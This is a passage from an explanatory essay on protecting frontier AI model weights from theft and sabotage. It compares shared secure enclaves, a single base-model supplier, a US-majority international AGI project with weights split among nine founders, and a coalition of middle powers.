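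The example leaves out some dangers of sharing. An intruder who gets into the building, or a corrupt guard or technician, could reach three sets of weights. More people would also have a legitimate reason to be there. Chips that keep the weights encrypted from everyone outside the company would reduce these risks, but none yet meet the standard that SL5 requires. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether enclaves need separate racks, rooms or buildings.

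Shared buildings would probably alarm China less than a merger. The government would show that it considered the weights important, but it wouldn't pool the companies' chips or stop them from selling access. The buildings would still be attractive targets, especially for a spy who wanted several companies' know-how or a saboteur who wanted to stop them all at once. The companies might object because a government that controlled the buildings could cut off their power.

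### One supplier of base models

Forethought's Pre-Training Project would supply base models to private companies. It could be small, which would help limit the number of insiders, but the companies need the weights for fine-tuning. Under the SL5 draft, they would have to fine-tune inside the project's enclaves, with signed code, and they still couldn't serve the finished models to the public from there.

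The project could get around this by keeping its best model isolated and giving the companies a weaker one. Forethought suggests something similar for a different purpose. To stop a leading developer from getting too far ahead, it could have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. ("Effective" means counting better methods as well as more chips.)

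Suppose computing power for the best models doubles every six months, as in the earlier example, and better methods halve the computing power needed every eight months. Effective computing power then grows about 11 times a year, so a tenfold gap would put such a model roughly 11 months behind the best. China's best models trail by about seven months on average, so on these assumptions China would gain nothing by stealing the weaker model from one of the companies, because it would already have a better one. The security of those companies would then matter much less, at least against China.

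China would still have a motive to steal the isolated model. The arrangement is a single project and might send the same signals as a merger, though it would look less like an attempt to keep AI for the US alone if several companies sold good products worldwide.

### Giving outsiders less reason to steal

Another approach is to make theft less worthwhile. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes a project modelled on Intelsat. Its nine founders would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions, but the largest decisions would also need the agreement of other founders. MacAskill calls the plan tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

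If countries outside the project agreed to stop training frontier models, they would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a share of its equity, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that the members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade. One of MacAskill's stated aims is to give outsiders less reason to steal the weights.

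In the earlier example, stealing weights worth 100 points gained China 70 if the project gave it no access. If the project gave China access worth 60, theft would add only 40. If China also had a 25% chance of getting caught and losing trade worth 80, the expected gain from theft would fall to 20, less than a third of the original 70. These figures are all invented.

The offer may be too small to have this effect. MacAskill reserves 10% of the equity for countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would get a little under 1%, although it could buy more. In return it would give up training its own frontier models and trust a project with an American majority. Weight theft is also hard to detect, so the threat of losing trade would deter China less. If China refused the offer, its motive to steal would be stronger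 than today, because the project's training runs would be perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise.

Dividing the model weights among several holders would make them harder to steal from storage, but not while the model is running. MacAskill would encrypt the weights and divide them among the project's nine founders, so that decrypting them required two-thirds to agree. He intends this mainly to stop the US from taking over, but it would also hinder thieves. If a thief had an independent 20% chance of breaching each founder's store, the chance of breaching at least six would be only about 0.3%. But the project has to bring the weights together to use them, so a thief could instead attack the data centre where the model is running.

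Half of those data centres would be in the US and the rest in other countries. The SL5 draft doesn't allow direct network connections between enclaves in different buildings, so moving large amounts of training data or weights between members would mean carrying encrypted drives across borders. The leaders of all nine countries would have access to switches that shut the data centres down, which would give a saboteur more people to target. The project would also depend on nine governments' vetting, and Fuchs reached Los Alamos because the Americans relied on Britain's assurances. MacAskill acknowledges that having more actors could make security harder.

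Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of middle-sized powers that excludes the US and China. Members would pool their chips, researchers and data, train base models at a few core sites, and might license the models to firms in member countries. The American companies would carry on as before, so the partnership would add another target for theft. China would have little reason to attack the partnership until its models matched the best American ones. Members would have less reason to steal from the US, because they would no longer depend on American companies for advanced AI.

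The partnership could also make American know-how easier to steal. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers who come from or work in countries other than the US and China, and they hope to attract many of them back to their home countries. Those who left American companies to join the partnership would bring what they had learned, and that knowledge would then be only as secure as the partnership.
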